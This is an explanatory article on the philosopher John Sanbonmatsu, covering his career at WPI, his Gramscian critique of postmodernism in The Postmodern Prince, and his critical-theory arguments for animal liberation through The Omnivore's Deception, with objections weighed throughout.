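# John Sanbonmatsu: career and main works

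## Who is John Sanbonmatsu, and how did he come to teach at WPI?

John Sanbonmatsu is an American philosopher who teaches at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), a Massachusetts university where most students study engineering or science. He became known for *The Postmodern Prince* (2004), a left-wing critique of postmodernism, the academic current that distrusts universal truths and general theories of society. Most of his later work concerns animals. In *The Omnivore's Deception* (2025), he argues for abolishing the meat, egg, dairy and fishing industries. In a 2023 book chapter, he argues against effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

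Sanbonmatsu calls himself a critical theorist. Critical theory is a tradition of social thought that examines domination in order to help end it. It is rooted in Marx and the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and social scientists, including Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, who wanted to know why people so often go along with arrangements that harm them. A critical theorist writing about a factory would ask who holds power over whom and which common beliefs make that power look natural, in order to help people who are trying to change it.

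In *We've made a civilizational error*, a Sentientism podcast interview, he said more briefly that the critical theorist "begins from the perspective of the world being unfree" and then asks how to build a free one. This is a large assumption, and someone who thinks existing societies are mostly free, or who wants the inquiry itself to settle the matter, will reject this starting point. He also identified himself with Western Marxism, the tradition of thinkers such as Adorno and Marcuse, who worked outside the Soviet orbit and wrote more about culture and philosophy than about economics. He wants a democratic socialism in place of capitalism, and he calls the Soviet Union, China and North Korea totalitarian.

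### Hampshire College and Santa Cruz

Sanbonmatsu earned his bachelor's degree in political science at Hampshire College in western Massachusetts. He describes it as an "experimental college" where students worked one on one with faculty to design their own curriculum, without tests or grades. Hampshire, which has since announced its closure, defended the system as a way of teaching. Professors wrote evaluations that cited particulars of each student's work to show the student its strengths and weaknesses. In WPI's *Magic Tricks* (2013), a campus-news interview, Sanbonmatsu recalled that he had done well at school but had "always secretly felt" that grades and tests got in the way of learning.

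As a student, Sanbonmatsu joined the movement against nuclear weapons and the solidarity movement that opposed US intervention in Central America. The latter was at its height in the 1980s, when its members campaigned against US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and the government side in El Salvador's civil war. He still believes that political ideas come from activism, and told Sentientism that socialist and anarchist theorists were "simply trying to catch up" with what people in social movements were already doing. He also called an interest in justice "a slippery slope", meaning approvingly that someone who accepts one claim of justice finds it hard to reject the next. By 1989 he had taken up the cause of animals, with an article in the left-wing *Z Magazine* on animal rights and the left.

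The philosopher Peter Singer also influenced Sanbonmatsu in those years. Sanbonmatsu was a utilitarian in college, like Singer, though he now jokes that he is a "recovering utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Utilitarians were early to take animals seriously because an animal's pain is as much a pain as a person's.

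Effective altruism emerged around 2010, partly out of Singer's writing on what the rich owe to the poor. Its members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and they have put money and careers into global health, the suffering of farmed animals and the prevention of human extinction. Many are not utilitarians, but they share the utilitarian habit of comparing outcomes numerically.

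For his doctorate he went to the History of Consciousness department at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The current catalogue entry, UC Santa Cruz's *History of Consciousness*, describes it as an interdisciplinary graduate programme centred in the humanities, with links to the social sciences and the arts, that studies forms of expression and social action in their historical, cultural and political settings. "Consciousness" here is closer to the sense in "class consciousness" than to the sense used in neuroscience.

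The History of Consciousness faculty organise the programme's work around problems, while most departments organise theirs around a discipline. Applicants should arrive with a fairly clear idea of their project, whereas doctoral students in an ordinary philosophy department can spend a year or two learning the field before settling on a question. Students can then draw on whatever fields the project needs, and affiliated faculty from elsewhere on campus give seminars and serve on dissertation committees. The seminar topics include global capitalism, race and gender, social movements, religion, science and technology, and psychoanalytic and semiotic theories of the image (semiotics is the study of signs). Postmodern theory took hold in American universities in several of these areas, so Sanbonmatsu probably encountered the theory his first book criticises while he was in the programme.

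By his own account, he was drawn to the programme by the same flexibility he had liked at Hampshire. The training also helps explain the range of interests that WPI lists for him. They include critical theory and Marxism, the thought of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, the sociology of intellectuals, existential phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as a person lives it), and critical animal studies, which joins radical social criticism to the defence of animals. Few philosophy departments would have trained anyone in all of these. Graduates of History of Consciousness find posts in many subjects, including literature, anthropology, sociology and philosophy.

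### Posts and rank

Apart from WPI, Sanbonmatsu has taught at the University of Illinois Chicago, DePaul University, and UC Santa Cruz. WPI hired him as an assistant professor in 2003, a year before *The Postmodern Prince* came out, and he has been in its Department of Humanities and Arts ever since.

Six years later, WPI (2009) announced that it was promoting him to associate professor with tenure, which made his post permanent, from July 1 of that year. It credited *The Postmodern Prince* with establishing him as "a leading critic of postmodernism". Universities praise the people they promote, so the phrase is better evidence of how his employer saw him than of his standing among other theorists. According to the same notice, he was finishing a book on animal rights. In 2013 he was working on a book about the politics of meat. If these were early versions of *The Omnivore's Deception*,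 the book took him at least sixteen years.

Sanbonmatsu remained an associate professor until 2025. In March of that year, WPI (2025) named him among 33 faculty members receiving promotion or tenure, and he became a full professor on July 1, two weeks after *The Omnivore's Deception* went on sale. Many online biographies predate the promotion and still list him as an associate professor.

### Teaching philosophy to engineers

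Responsible Eating and Living's page for a podcast interview, *John Sanbonmatsu, The Omnivore's Deception*, lists ethics, politics, existentialism and the philosophy of film among his courses. The podcast directory fyyd adds the philosophy of technology.

In the 2013 interview, he said one daunting part of the job was getting students to "question the ideology of the sciences", by which he meant the view that nature, including living creatures, is "nothing but objects to be manipulated for our use". In the Marxist tradition, "ideology" means a set of beliefs that makes some arrangement of power look like plain fact. On that reading, he objects to the unexamined idea of what the natural world is for that students pick up along with their physics, not to the physics itself. In the 1940s, Adorno and his colleague Max Horkheimer similarly argued that modern reason had been reduced to a means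 of controlling nature and, through it, people.

Sanbonmatsu did not defend the claim in the interview, a short item for campus readers. An obvious objection is that many biologists who treat birds as objects of study, explaining their migration by hormones and the earth's magnetic field, also spend their lives trying to protect them. The charge applies better to engineering, or to animal science that serves farming, where the purpose is use from the start.

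He also argued for keeping philosophers at a technical university. He joked, admitting he was "happily biased", that all science and technology are properly grounded in philosophy. More seriously, he said that people who cannot reflect critically on their own values risk developing harmful knowledge. His example was the world's consumption of resources. To imagine the earth in 500 years if nobody thinks properly about where things are heading, he said, "picture Mars today". He found the work rewarding because students come to see how much more "interesting and troubling" the world is once they question their commonsense attitude to society and its institutions.

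He also does magic tricks in class. He told WPI that he took up magic as a hobby after becoming interested in Derren Brown, a British entertainer whose act relies on psychology, and he now performs semi-professionally in the Boston area. The tricks help him teach Plato's metaphysics. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that the world people see and touch is less real than a realm of "forms", which only thought can reach. For example, every circle on a blackboard is slightly off, yet geometers reason about a perfect circle that nobody has ever seen. Magic tricks help students understand the argument's appeal, because they seem to see something they know is impossible. Sanbonmatsu says he wants to show "how precarious our hold on reality really is" when people rely on their senses alone.

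A trick proves that the senses can mislead, but it gives nobody a reason to believe in Plato's forms, and one good way to find out how a trick works is to look harder. Sanbonmatsu explains the forms in the classroom as Plato's doctrine, and he does not share Plato's low opinion of the senses. On Sentientism, where he cited the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he complained that a narrowly scientific idea of knowledge has taught people to be sceptical of what they learn through their own bodies. He thinks people have access to the experience of others through the body and through empathy, and that many other animals share this capacity.

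### Main publications

WPI counts *The Omnivore's Deception* as his third book, with the collection he edited in 2011 as one of the three. WPI's profile of him dates the book to 2024 and gives a subtitle ending "and the Nature of Moral Life", but it came out later than planned and under a different subtitle. IndiePubs' *The Omnivore's Deception* (2025), a bookseller's listing, gives the publication date as 17 June 2025. WPI reported that the book won the gold medal for environment and ecology in the Independent Publisher Book Awards a year later.

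He has written for general readers as well. AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, mentions pieces in the *Christian Science Monitor* and *Tikkun* and a blog at the *Huffington Post*. His main publications are these:

- 1989: article on animal rights and the left, *Z Magazine*
- 2004: *The Postmodern Prince* (Monthly Review Press), subtitled *Critical Theory, Left Strategy, and the Making of a New Political Subject*
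- 2011: *Critical Theory and Animal Liberation*, as editor (Rowman & Littlefield)
- 2023: "Effective Altruism and the Reified Mind", in *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, edited by Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen (Oxford University Press)
- 2023: "Murder, She Wrote: How 'Femivorism' Legitimates the Meat Economy", in *The Humane Hoax*, edited by Hope Bohanec (Lantern Books)
- 2025: *The Omnivore's Deception* (New York University Press), subtitled *What We Get Wrong about Meat, Animals, and Ourselves*

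## What does The Postmodern Prince argue?

In *The Postmodern Prince*, Sanbonmatsu argues that the left has lacked a strategy since the 1960s, partly because of postmodern theory, and that its separate movements must unite if they want to replace capitalism. The title alludes to Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written around 1513 to advise rulers on gaining and keeping power. It ends with a plea for a leader who would unite Italy and drive out foreign armies.

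Four centuries later, Antonio Gramsci, a leader of the Italian Communist Party, took up the idea in notebooks he wrote in one of Mussolini's prisons. He thought no single person could now do what Machiavelli had wanted, and that the "modern prince" would have to be a political party that could turn the scattered grievances of workers and peasants into one collective will. *Can Prefigurative Politics Replace Political Strategy?*, an essay on the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011, quotes Gramsci's description of the party as both the organiser of this will and its "active, operative expression".

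By 2004 working-class parties in the West had declined, and the Soviet Union had discredited the revolutionary party for many people on the left. Sanbonmatsu therefore looks for a successor. In his review, Francis Raven (2005) says the book's central question is whether the "now-dispersed forces of emancipation" can find or invent a new form.

### How the left lost its strategy

Sanbonmatsu starts with the New Left, the young radicals whom the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War drew into politics in the 1960s. He thinks they cared too much about self-expression, a tendency he calls "expressivism". As Raven explains it, showing that you were on the right side of an argument came to matter more than working out how to win it. According to the book's publisher, Monthly Review, this habit divided the New Left and prepared the ground for postmodernism. The connection is fairly intuitive,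 since people who go into politics to express who they are have a reason to organise separately from people with different lives, and to see a compromise that might win over a majority as a betrayal. They will probably also like postmodernism's celebration of difference and its arguments against trusting anyone who claims to speak for everybody.

The history is more complicated than this. The activists who registered Black voters in Mississippi in 1964 had a clear strategy. When Students for a Democratic Society, the largest New Left organisation, fell apart in 1969, its factions were fighting over who would lead the revolution, and they had too many theories of strategy. Sanbonmatsu could reply that shouting a revolutionary line at a convention is also a kind of self-expression.

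He also thinks expressivism helped the capitalism that the New Left opposed, because the young radicals helped destroy older middle-class norms that had put "subjective limits on consumerism". Raven concludes that if politics is only self-expression, the market can supply people's politics as well as their clothes.

French theory then gave American academics a reason to distrust strategy altogether. Raven calls this body of work "critical theory", as many literature departments do, although Sanbonmatsu takes that name from the Frankfurt School. The main target is Michel Foucault, who described some of his studies as "archaeology". He uncovered the unspoken rules that governed what people in a given period could say and think about subjects such as madness. In work of this kind, a person is less the author of her ideas than a "site of discourse", a point where the language and institutions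 of her time meet.

Sanbonmatsu objects that a strategy needs somebody to carry it out. A worker on strike has to believe she understands something about her situation and can change it, and a theory that explains her beliefs as effects of discourse gives her no reason to trust them. According to an unsigned reader's review on LibraryCat, a library catalogue site, the fourth chapter also argues that once the theorist has dismissed everyone else's experience, only the theorist can explain anything.

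Sanbonmatsu explains why such theory flourished in economic terms. Marx distinguished a thing's use value, which is what someone can do with it, from its exchange value, which is what it can be traded for. Scholars in a university that works like a business compete for posts by publishing, so they need their theories to look new, whether or not anyone can use them. A difficult style makes a theory look new with less effort than a discovery would. Sanbonmatsu argues that this led to a large number of theory books with little original in them besides the prose.

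These incentives could well explain why academics publish bad theory, but judging whether the theory is bad still requires reading it. The same incentives reward work on Gramsci. *Comrade Gramsci's Progeny*, an essay on Gramsci scholarship, describes a "Gramsci industry" from which writers and publishers profit. WPI cited *The Postmodern Prince* itself when it gave Sanbonmatsu tenure.

Other writers on the left had made similar complaints. *Postmodernism, Protest, and the New Social Movements* calls deconstruction, the method of reading associated with Jacques Derrida, "ultimately disabling" as a form of politics. Barbara Epstein's *Postmodernism and the Left*, published in New Politics, describes a university subculture that increasingly insisted it was the intellectual left. Sanbonmatsu adds a historical argument that the left's own mistakes helped produce postmodern theory. He criticized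 postmodernism again in "Postmodernism and the corruption of the academic intelligentsia", an essay that Panitch and Leys (2006) included in the annual *Socialist Register 2006*.

### Hegemony and the people who build it

Sanbonmatsu's remedy comes from Gramsci. Dinesh Wadiwel, who wrote *Animals and Capital*, interviewed Sanbonmatsu about the main ideas for the journal *Anthropos* in 2023.

Gramsci used "hegemony" to mean rule that rests on consent, with most people accepting their rulers' values as common sense, though people on the left often use the word for any kind of dominance. A government can rule with police and soldiers alone, but its rule is much more secure with this consent. One of Sanbonmatsu's examples is women's suffrage, which feminists marched, wrote letters, broke the law and set fires to win, and which hardly anyone in the United States now treats as an open question.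 He concludes that an oppressed group has to establish its own common sense as well as overthrow its rulers.

He thinks the political right has understood this better. Following the British theorist Stuart Hall, he says that Margaret Thatcher went beyond defending the existing order and displaced the Labour Party by changing what voters regarded as normal, through appeals to self-reliance and national greatness.

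Sanbonmatsu contrasts this with a liberal view of politics as compromise between existing blocs. The contrast is too sharp, at least as an account of Gramsci. *Perry Anderson's Long Goodbye*, an essay in The Nation on a historian of hegemony, points out that leadership by consent always involves some concession to the people being led. Sanbonmatsu also says that legal reforms for animals will come only after the movement has won enough social consent, but laws sometimes change before public opinion does. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, and a year later Gallup found that only about a fifth of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people.

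Gramsci called the work of building consent "moral and intellectual leadership". A movement has to persuade at least a significant minority of society that it has a better alternative, and Sanbonmatsu thinks it needs its own leaders to do this. People seldom work out on their own how the system they live under operates, and those in power have no interest in explaining it. Workers who know only that they are angry may turn to the far right. Gramsci therefore distinguished people who know from people who do not. This sounds condescending, but Sanbonmatsu replies that the aim is to end the distinction by spreading the knowledge until the people who are now led can lead.

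"Organic intellectuals" do much of this teaching. Gramsci observed that everyone thinks, but not everyone has thinking as a job, just as someone can fry an egg without being a cook. Among professional thinkers, "traditional" intellectuals present themselves as independent while mostly defending the existing order. Sanbonmatsu gives the psychologist Steven Pinker as a current example. An organic intellectual comes out of the working life of a class and speaks as a member of it. One example would be a shop steward who negotiates over pay, explains to colleagues why it is low, and gets them talking about a different kind of society. The capitalist class also has organic intellectuals, and Sanbonmatsu loosely counts mainstream journalists among them.

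### The burning corridor

A movement may have leaders and still aim for too little. To explain why, Sanbonmatsu asks Wadiwel to imagine standing at the end of a corridor that leads to three rooms. You have visited all three, so you seem to have three choices. Then a fire blocks the way you came in, and none of the rooms has a window or an exit. You run past them to the far end of the corridor and find a second corridor and a stairwell.

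Sanbonmatsu takes from Gramsci the lesson that people learn what is possible by exercising their will. Someone who only observes a situation from the outside will misjudge what can be done in it. Sanbonmatsu uses "praxis" to mean this process, in which theory guides action and action reveals facts that correct the theory.

The example supports the modest claim that people search harder when they have to and find things they had missed. Sanbonmatsu makes a stronger claim later in the interview. He says that the revolutionary "conjures" the stairwell in the process of seeking it, and he compares political possibilities to an electron whose position becomes fixed only when someone observes it. But the builders put the stairwell there, and a physicist who measures an electron cannot choose where it will be. Some corridors also have no stairwell. Sanbonmatsu grants that not everything is possible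 and quotes Marx's remark that people make their own history, though not in circumstances of their choosing.

A strike would be a better example, because what the workers believe helps to determine whether it succeeds. If each worker believes that the others will walk out, they all do and the strike succeeds, but if each expects to be alone, nobody walks out and the pessimists turn out to be right. The American philosopher William James made this point about belief in "The Will to Believe" in 1896. This is slightly awkward for Sanbonmatsu, who uses "pragmatist" for his opponents, because James was a founder of pragmatism.

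Sanbonmatsu uses the word "pragmatist" in its everyday sense, for someone who limits their goals to fit current conditions. His pragmatist sees that the meat industry is powerful and that the public thinks little about animal rights, and so sponsors a law against gestation crates, the narrow stalls that confine pregnant pigs, instead of trying to stop farmers from breeding pigs for slaughter. The pragmatist also warns other activists not to put people off with videos of slaughter. Sanbonmatsu sees the same error in the liberals who called Bernie Sanders's proposals unrealistic during the 2016 presidential campaign. He thinks they treated public opinion as fixed when a skilful politician with a movement behind him might have changed it.

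Defenders of the crate campaign can use the corridor analogy too. In 2018, nearly 63 percent of California voters backed a measure that barred the sale of pork from pigs bred in extreme confinement. The reformers could not have been sure of that majority without campaigning, so they too were finding out what was possible by acting. The analogy does not show that reforms of this kind lead away from abolition, so Sanbonmatsu needs a further argument for that. It also gives activists no way to tell in advance whether there is a stairwell at the end of the corridor.

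### A prince made of many movements

Sanbonmatsu proposes as the successor "a unified movement in which many diverse movements come together", a definition that Raven quotes. These movements would form the core of a new civilisation, and ZNetwork's author page, *John Sanbonmatsu*, adds that he wants the unified movement to be international. He illustrates the idea with a portrait of César Chávez, the leader of the United Farm Workers, in which the Mexican artist Octavio Ocampo formed Chávez's face from the people in Chávez's movement. Sanbonmatsu admits that the picture shows unity within only one movement and asks the reader to extend it to many. Members would start from their own experience of struggle and come to see, through empathy, how other people's oppression is connected to theirs. No form of oppression would take priority. The LibraryCat reviewer, who apparently wanted more Marxism,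 was annoyed that he rejects the idea that everything comes down to class.

He distinguishes this from the "multitude" of Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, whose *Empire* (2000) was then the most widely discussed book of left-wing theory. Their multitude is also made up of many groups, but by Raven's account Hardt and Negri put the groups' differences ahead of their ability to act together. Sanbonmatsu thinks this priority diverts energy from political goals to questions of identity.

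The political theorist Peter Breiner (2006), reviewing the book in *Perspectives on Politics*, praised its "great and admirable ambition" and its critical reckoning with the New Left and academic postmodernism. But he did not think Sanbonmatsu had written a new *Modern Prince*, and he thought the book suggested only "very sketchily" what a united left with a programme would look like. Raven liked the book more but also could not see how the postmodern prince was supposed to arise. Raven repeats this in *Politics*, a second version of the review, but adds that the book makes you want to join a movement.

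Sanbonmatsu's remedy supports Breiner's point. Gramsci's prince was a kind of organisation that already existed, with members, newspapers and officials, and he gave it a specific task, allying factory workers in northern Italy with peasants in the south. Sanbonmatsu describes how a united movement would feel and what it would understand, but leaves open who would make its decisions. If a slaughterhouse workers' union and an animal rights group both belonged to it, and the union wanted to keep a plant open, a rule that no oppression takes priority would not settle the matter. Nineteen years later, he told Wadiwel that it "remains unclear" whether an animal liberation movement could organise around any one class. In the same interview, he complained that the present movement is too middle-class and partly blamed its effective altruist backers.

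Sanbonmatsu could answer Breiner by appealing to the corridor. If people discover political forms by acting, no theorist can design the postmodern prince in advance, and readers should expect only a sketch. This reply is fair, but it weakens his case against the postmodernists, because much of that case was that they failed to offer a strategy.

The best answer from Sanbonmatsu's critics concerns leadership. A movement that claims to see society as a whole has to decide whose view of the whole is correct, and twentieth-century communist parties often did so by silencing everyone else. Foucault tried to do politics without that claim. In 1971 he helped to found the Prisons Information Group, which collected and published French prisoners' own accounts of prison conditions. So distrust of grand theory need not prevent political action. Occupy Wall Street, another example, had no revolutionary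 party and never agreed on a programme, yet its slogan about the 99 percent changed how many Americans talked about inequality, which is the kind of change in common sense that Gramsci prized.

Alex Law, reviewing the *Socialist Register* essay in Variant's *Telling the Truth* (2006), made a related point from the left. Sanbonmatsu blamed postmodernists for giving up the idea of truth that critics of the powerful need, and Law answered that "maybe there was a bit more to it than that". Law thought the defeats of the 1960s and 1970s had given radicals good reason to re-examine their confidence in truth, and he quoted Adorno, one of Sanbonmatsu's Frankfurt School forebears, in support.

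Sanbonmatsu knows that Gramsci's ideas could lead to totalitarianism. Raven credits him with treating this danger carefully, but finished the book unsure that he had escaped it. In a note to the Wadiwel interview, Sanbonmatsu quotes the Black narrator of Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man*, who realises that the Communist organisers in Harlem saw him and his neighbours as names on ballots. Even Ocampo's portrait of Chávez is a little worrying, because it combines a whole movement into one man's face, and in the late 1970s Chávez drove many staff and critics out of the union.

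Chamsy Ojeili, in *The "Advance Without Authority"*, agrees that socialists who ruled in the workers' name discredited themselves, but he argues that the postmodernists' answer, a politics without universal claims, is not a coherent way to free anyone. Foucault's prison group illustrates the difficulty, because the prisoners' reports could move only readers who already believed that nobody should have to live in such conditions.

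Animals cannot join a movement or correct its leaders, so people who defend them have to speak for them. Sanbonmatsu acknowledges this, telling Wadiwel that animal advocates cannot be organic intellectuals in Gramsci's sense because they do not belong to the group they defend. He seems to have had animals in mind by 2004. The LibraryCat reviewer says that the last chapter, which builds an ethics out of Gramsci and Merleau-Ponty, ends by arguing for the inclusion of animal rights, and Raven notes that the new unity would not be "merely humanist". Neither Raven nor the publisher's summary mentions animals, so they were probably a late and fairly small part of the argument. The hosts of Animal Voices, a Canadian programme, introduced him in a 2007 interview as someone who used Marx, Gramsci and Merleau-Ponty to take animals seriously. He already had a second book on the way by then.

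## How did he bring critical theory to the treatment of animals?

Sanbonmatsu first asked the left to take up the cause of animals in October 1989, when *Z Magazine* ran his article "Animal Liberation: Should the Left Care?". He had become a vegetarian in college after reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. In *Animal Liberation And Critical Theory. Interview With John Sanbonmatsu* (2013), an interview with the Italian website Asinus Novus, he said it then took him years to see more in the subject than vegetarianism. He expected the article to anger the magazine's readers, but he told Wadiwel that "there was no reaction at all".

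He thinks the left has barely changed since. In 2013 he complained that *The Nation* had covered world food politics without any contributor mentioning animals. He later told Wadiwel that *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, had published a defence of factory farming.

In the Asinus Novus interview, he returned to the question of the 1989 article and began with human victims. He said that people who want to harm others first call them animals, and often borrow methods developed for animals. Ranchers used barbed wire on cattle before armies strung it around prison camps, and Zyklon B, the poison used in the Nazi gas chambers, was an insecticide. He added that a society with slaughterhouses cannot honestly call itself free. The barbed wire example shows only that tools for controlling animals can also be used on people, and a socialist could oppose prison camps and still eat beef. The claim about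 freedom matters more to his case, but it will persuade only people who already think a pig can be unfree in the sense socialists care about.

### The 2011 collection

*Critical Theory and Animal Liberation* began when Renzo Llorente, a Marxist philosopher in Spain, suggested that he and Sanbonmatsu edit a book about capitalism and animals. Llorente had to withdraw as co-editor, and Sanbonmatsu widened the book to include feminism, the Frankfurt School and the study of ideology. He wanted to give space to new writers in critical animal studies, which he told Wadiwel was still a very small field. The publisher presented the 2011 book, which has fifteen contributors, as the first collection to look at animals from the left tradition in social thought.

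In his introduction, Sanbonmatsu asks how close people must get to their own society's violence against animals before they see it as "atrocity". A review excerpted in United Poultry Concerns' *Animal Liberation, Critical Theory, and Critique of Locavorism!* (2012) quotes his contrast between the cruelties that shock the public and "the smoothly functioning planetary system of routine extermination". For example, killing a few million hens to contain a bird flu outbreak makes the news, but American slaughterhouses kill more than twenty million chickens on an ordinary day.

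He also warns animal advocates that they cannot ignore capitalism, because a company facing a strict law in one country can move its laboratories or farms to another. This matters for reformers as much as for revolutionaries, since a ban on battery cages achieves little if supermarkets then import eggs from caged hens.

Karen Davis, the founder of United Poultry Concerns, described several chapters in a review, *Critical Theory and Animal Liberation*. Llorente, a contributor, applies Marx's idea of alienation to animals. Marx thought factory workers lost control of their work and of what they made, and that shoppers saw only the finished article and not the labour that went into it. Shoppers who buy a shrink-wrapped chicken breast likewise see nothing of the bird's life.

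Dennis Soron writes about roadkill. Drivers see dead animals on the road and feel that nobody is responsible, and toy companies have sold children toy versions of squashed animals as a joke. This is a problem for Sanbonmatsu's introduction, because these drivers are already very close to the violence and still do not see it as an atrocity.

Vasile Stanescu's chapter is about "locavores", people who favour food from nearby farms. He discusses Joel Salatin, a Virginia farmer who says animals have no souls and so "when they die, they just die". Stanescu finds it odd that locavores vividly describe the horrors of factory farms and then remove any reason to object to them.

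Davis, who wrote a chapter of the book and so was not a neutral judge, called Sanbonmatsu's introduction "masterful" but objected that the contributors blame capitalism and Western philosophy too much. People held bullfights, cockfights and animal sacrifices long before capitalism, and in many cultures outside the West. She also worried that theorists could obscure the animals with "a rhetoric of abstraction". The reviewer for the field's own *Journal for Critical Animal Studies* praised the book for moving beyond the liberal ethics behind most animal rights theory, according to an extract on the bookseller Fishpond's page for *Critical Theory and Animal Liberation*. The wider left seems to have given the book about as much attention as it gave the article.

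### A system older than capitalism

Sanbonmatsu agrees with Davis that the trouble began long before capitalism. He uses "speciesism" to mean a whole system of human domination over animals, which he calls a "mode of production". Marx and Engels used that phrase for the way a society organises the work that keeps it alive. Under feudalism, for example, peasants worked land that lords controlled, and under capitalism workers sell their labour to owners. Marx argued that each arrangement gives rise to laws and beliefs that justify it.

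Humans have used animals for food, clothing and transport for thousands of years, and Sanbonmatsu thinks they have developed beliefs that make this look natural. These beliefs change with the economy. He cites Marx's remark that Descartes, who described animals as machines, saw them "with the eyes of the manufacturing period", while people in the Middle Ages had seen them as assistants. His modern example is a 2018 report in which the World Wildlife Fund and the Zoological Society of London defended nature by valuing its services to the world economy at up to $125 trillion a year.

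Sanbonmatsu goes beyond Marx in saying that people get not only food and labour from animals but also what he called, in the Asinus Novus interview, "existential solace". "We matter because the other beings don't," he said. He therefore thinks the exploitation of workers is an imperfect model for the exploitation of animals, and he said that "capitalists don't literally eat their workers".

This stretches Marx's concept a long way. Marx's modes of production replace one another, so the concept helps explain why societies change. A mode that has lasted ten thousand years, through feudalism, capitalism and Soviet communism, cannot explain why the number of land animals killed for food has risen roughly tenfold since the early 1960s. Sanbonmatsu needs capitalism to explain that increase, and he readily brings it in. He also told Wadiwel in an interview that speciesism is a universal feature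 of the human condition, and that Aboriginal creation stories reflect a view of animals quite different from that of modern wildlife managers.

His narrower claim, that ending capitalism would not by itself close the slaughterhouses, is more convincing. The Soviet Union is good evidence for this, since it moved livestock onto collective farms and continued to slaughter them.

The theory also leaves him with a political problem. If human beings as such are the oppressors, then the workers whom Marx expected to free humanity are oppressors too. Nor can animals organise to free themselves. "Draft horses can't call a general strike across New England," he told Wadiwel. He found it hard to think of any dominant class that chose to give up its way of life, and conceded that his movement seems to lack "a plausible account" of how animals are to be freed.

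### What Singer and Joy leave out

Singer treats speciesism as a prejudice comparable to racism. In his view, someone who would never cause a child pain for a trivial reason, but will cause a pig the same pain for a sandwich, gives the pig's pain too little weight. Sanbonmatsu thinks this is true but incomplete. He complains that Singer starts *Animal Liberation* by discussing prejudice, turns to "man's dominion" in a later chapter, and never adequately explains how the two are related.

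The psychologist Melanie Joy comes closer to his view. In *Why We Love Dogs, Eat Pigs, and Wear Cows* (2010) she popularised "carnism", her word for the belief system that makes it seem natural to eat some animals and keep others as pets. She asks readers to imagine that the meat in front of them is dog. Sanbonmatsu praises her for reaching a wide audience, but says she mistakes the beliefs that justify a system for the system itself. He counted 51 uses of "consumer" in her book and none of "capitalism".

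The disagreement affects what activists should do. If speciesism is a prejudice, they should argue with people, and in the meantime support reforms that reduce suffering. If carnism is the problem, they should make people aware of it and make vegan food easy to find until vegans become the majority, which Joy expects to happen. Sanbonmatsu wants activists to join the anticapitalist movement and make animals central to it, while building institutions and alliances of their own. He regards veganism as "the least we can do", and told Asinus Novus that capitalism could easily accommodate "twenty million vegans and five billion meat-eaters". He saw no prospect of significant progress until capitalism had fallen or grown much weaker.

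Sanbonmatsu is too pessimistic here. Mink farming has shrunk dramatically since the mid-2010s, after campaigners persuaded shoppers, fashion houses and several governments to turn against fur, even though capitalism remains strong. He could reply that fur is a small luxury trade, while chicken is an everyday food. But he also told Wadiwel that companies create consumers and their desires, and fur companies were unable to sustain demand for their product.

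### The reply to Michael Pollan

Michael Pollan's bestseller *The Omnivore's Dilemma* (2006) traced several meals back to their sources. Pollan was appalled by industrial feedlots and impressed by Salatin's farm, where cattle and chickens lived on grass, and he concluded that people could eat meat with a clear conscience if the animals had lived well. Sanbonmatsu argued against this view for years before he published a book about it. In *Blood and Soil*, a review of Lierre Keith's *The Vegetarian Myth*, he said that critics of animal rights win readers because their prejudices "happen to coincide with the bad conscience of the majority". By 2013 he was planning what he called a short book on locavores, because he thought they were a real threat to animal rights though not to industrial farming. The 360-page book, *The Omnivore's Deception*, came out in 2025.

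In the interview *John Sanbonmatsu Thinks You're Lying to Yourself About Food*, he told Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, that the book is not mainly about factory farms. He described three kinds of deception. Meat companies spend heavily on persuading the public, writers such as Pollan and the novelist Barbara Kingsolver tell readers that they can kill animals kindly, and people deceive themselves. He thinks the first two would fail without the third.

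He calls this self-deception "bad faith", a term from the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre. A person in bad faith hides a truth from himself to avoid responsibility for his choices. Sanbonmatsu had worked on the idea in a 2014 chapter, "The Animal of Bad Faith", which he discussed in a 2020 podcast episode from Always for Animal Rights, *John Sanbonmatsu discusses how bad faith perpetuates the ideological system of speciesism*. He sometimes asks his students whether they think of themselves as seeking knowledge. They all raise their hands, but none do when he then offers to show them films of animals being killed, just before lunch.

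The students would probably also decline to watch a hip replacement, and nobody would conclude that they secretly disapprove of surgery. A better test is whether people avoid information that would not make them queasy. Patients who cannot bear to watch an operation will still want to know the hospital's record, but many people who eat pork would rather not read even a dry account of how farmers keep pigs. That looks like bad faith, though it may be ordinary squeamishness about a subject they associate with blood.

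Sanbonmatsu's comparisons are deliberately extreme. In Current Affairs' *Q&A*, he calls the animal economy "the greatest system of mass violence and injustice" in history and compares it to genocide. He told Robinson that people kill about 80 billion land animals and two to three trillion sea animals a year. The comparison with genocide fits overfished species better than chickens, because people who commit genocide want a group to disappear, while farmers breed more chickens every year.

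Cynthia Naydani, of the University of Edinburgh's veterinary school, summarises the book's four parts in her *Review of The Omnivore's Deception* (2026). Sanbonmatsu starts with the environmental damage done by industrial farming. He then compares defences of the new meat economy with old defences of slavery, and livestock farming with domestic violence. In the third part, he interprets accounts of slaughter in memoirs by women who have taken up farming as a wish to be "co-equals in the death cult of patriarchy". This interpretation is hard to test, and some of the women may have killed pigs simply for food. The last part sets out the evidence that animals are conscious.

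### "One bad day"

The case for humane farming is strongest when a steer spends eighteen months on pasture with his herd, with plenty to eat and a vet when he is ill, and then dies instantly in a field he knows. Defenders of such farms say he has had "one bad day". He would never have lived if nobody ate beef, and a wild animal's death from hunger or a predator is usually worse. Cattle can also graze on land too dry or steep for crops. If his life was good and his death painless, it is hard to say who is worse off.

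Sanbonmatsu first answers Pollan by arguing that animals on small farms suffer too, since farmers castrate them and take calves from their mothers. He also says that nobody could supply a billion people with meat this way without ruining the planet. Both are strong objections to existing farms, but a careful farmer could stop these practices and supply a few people with a little beef.

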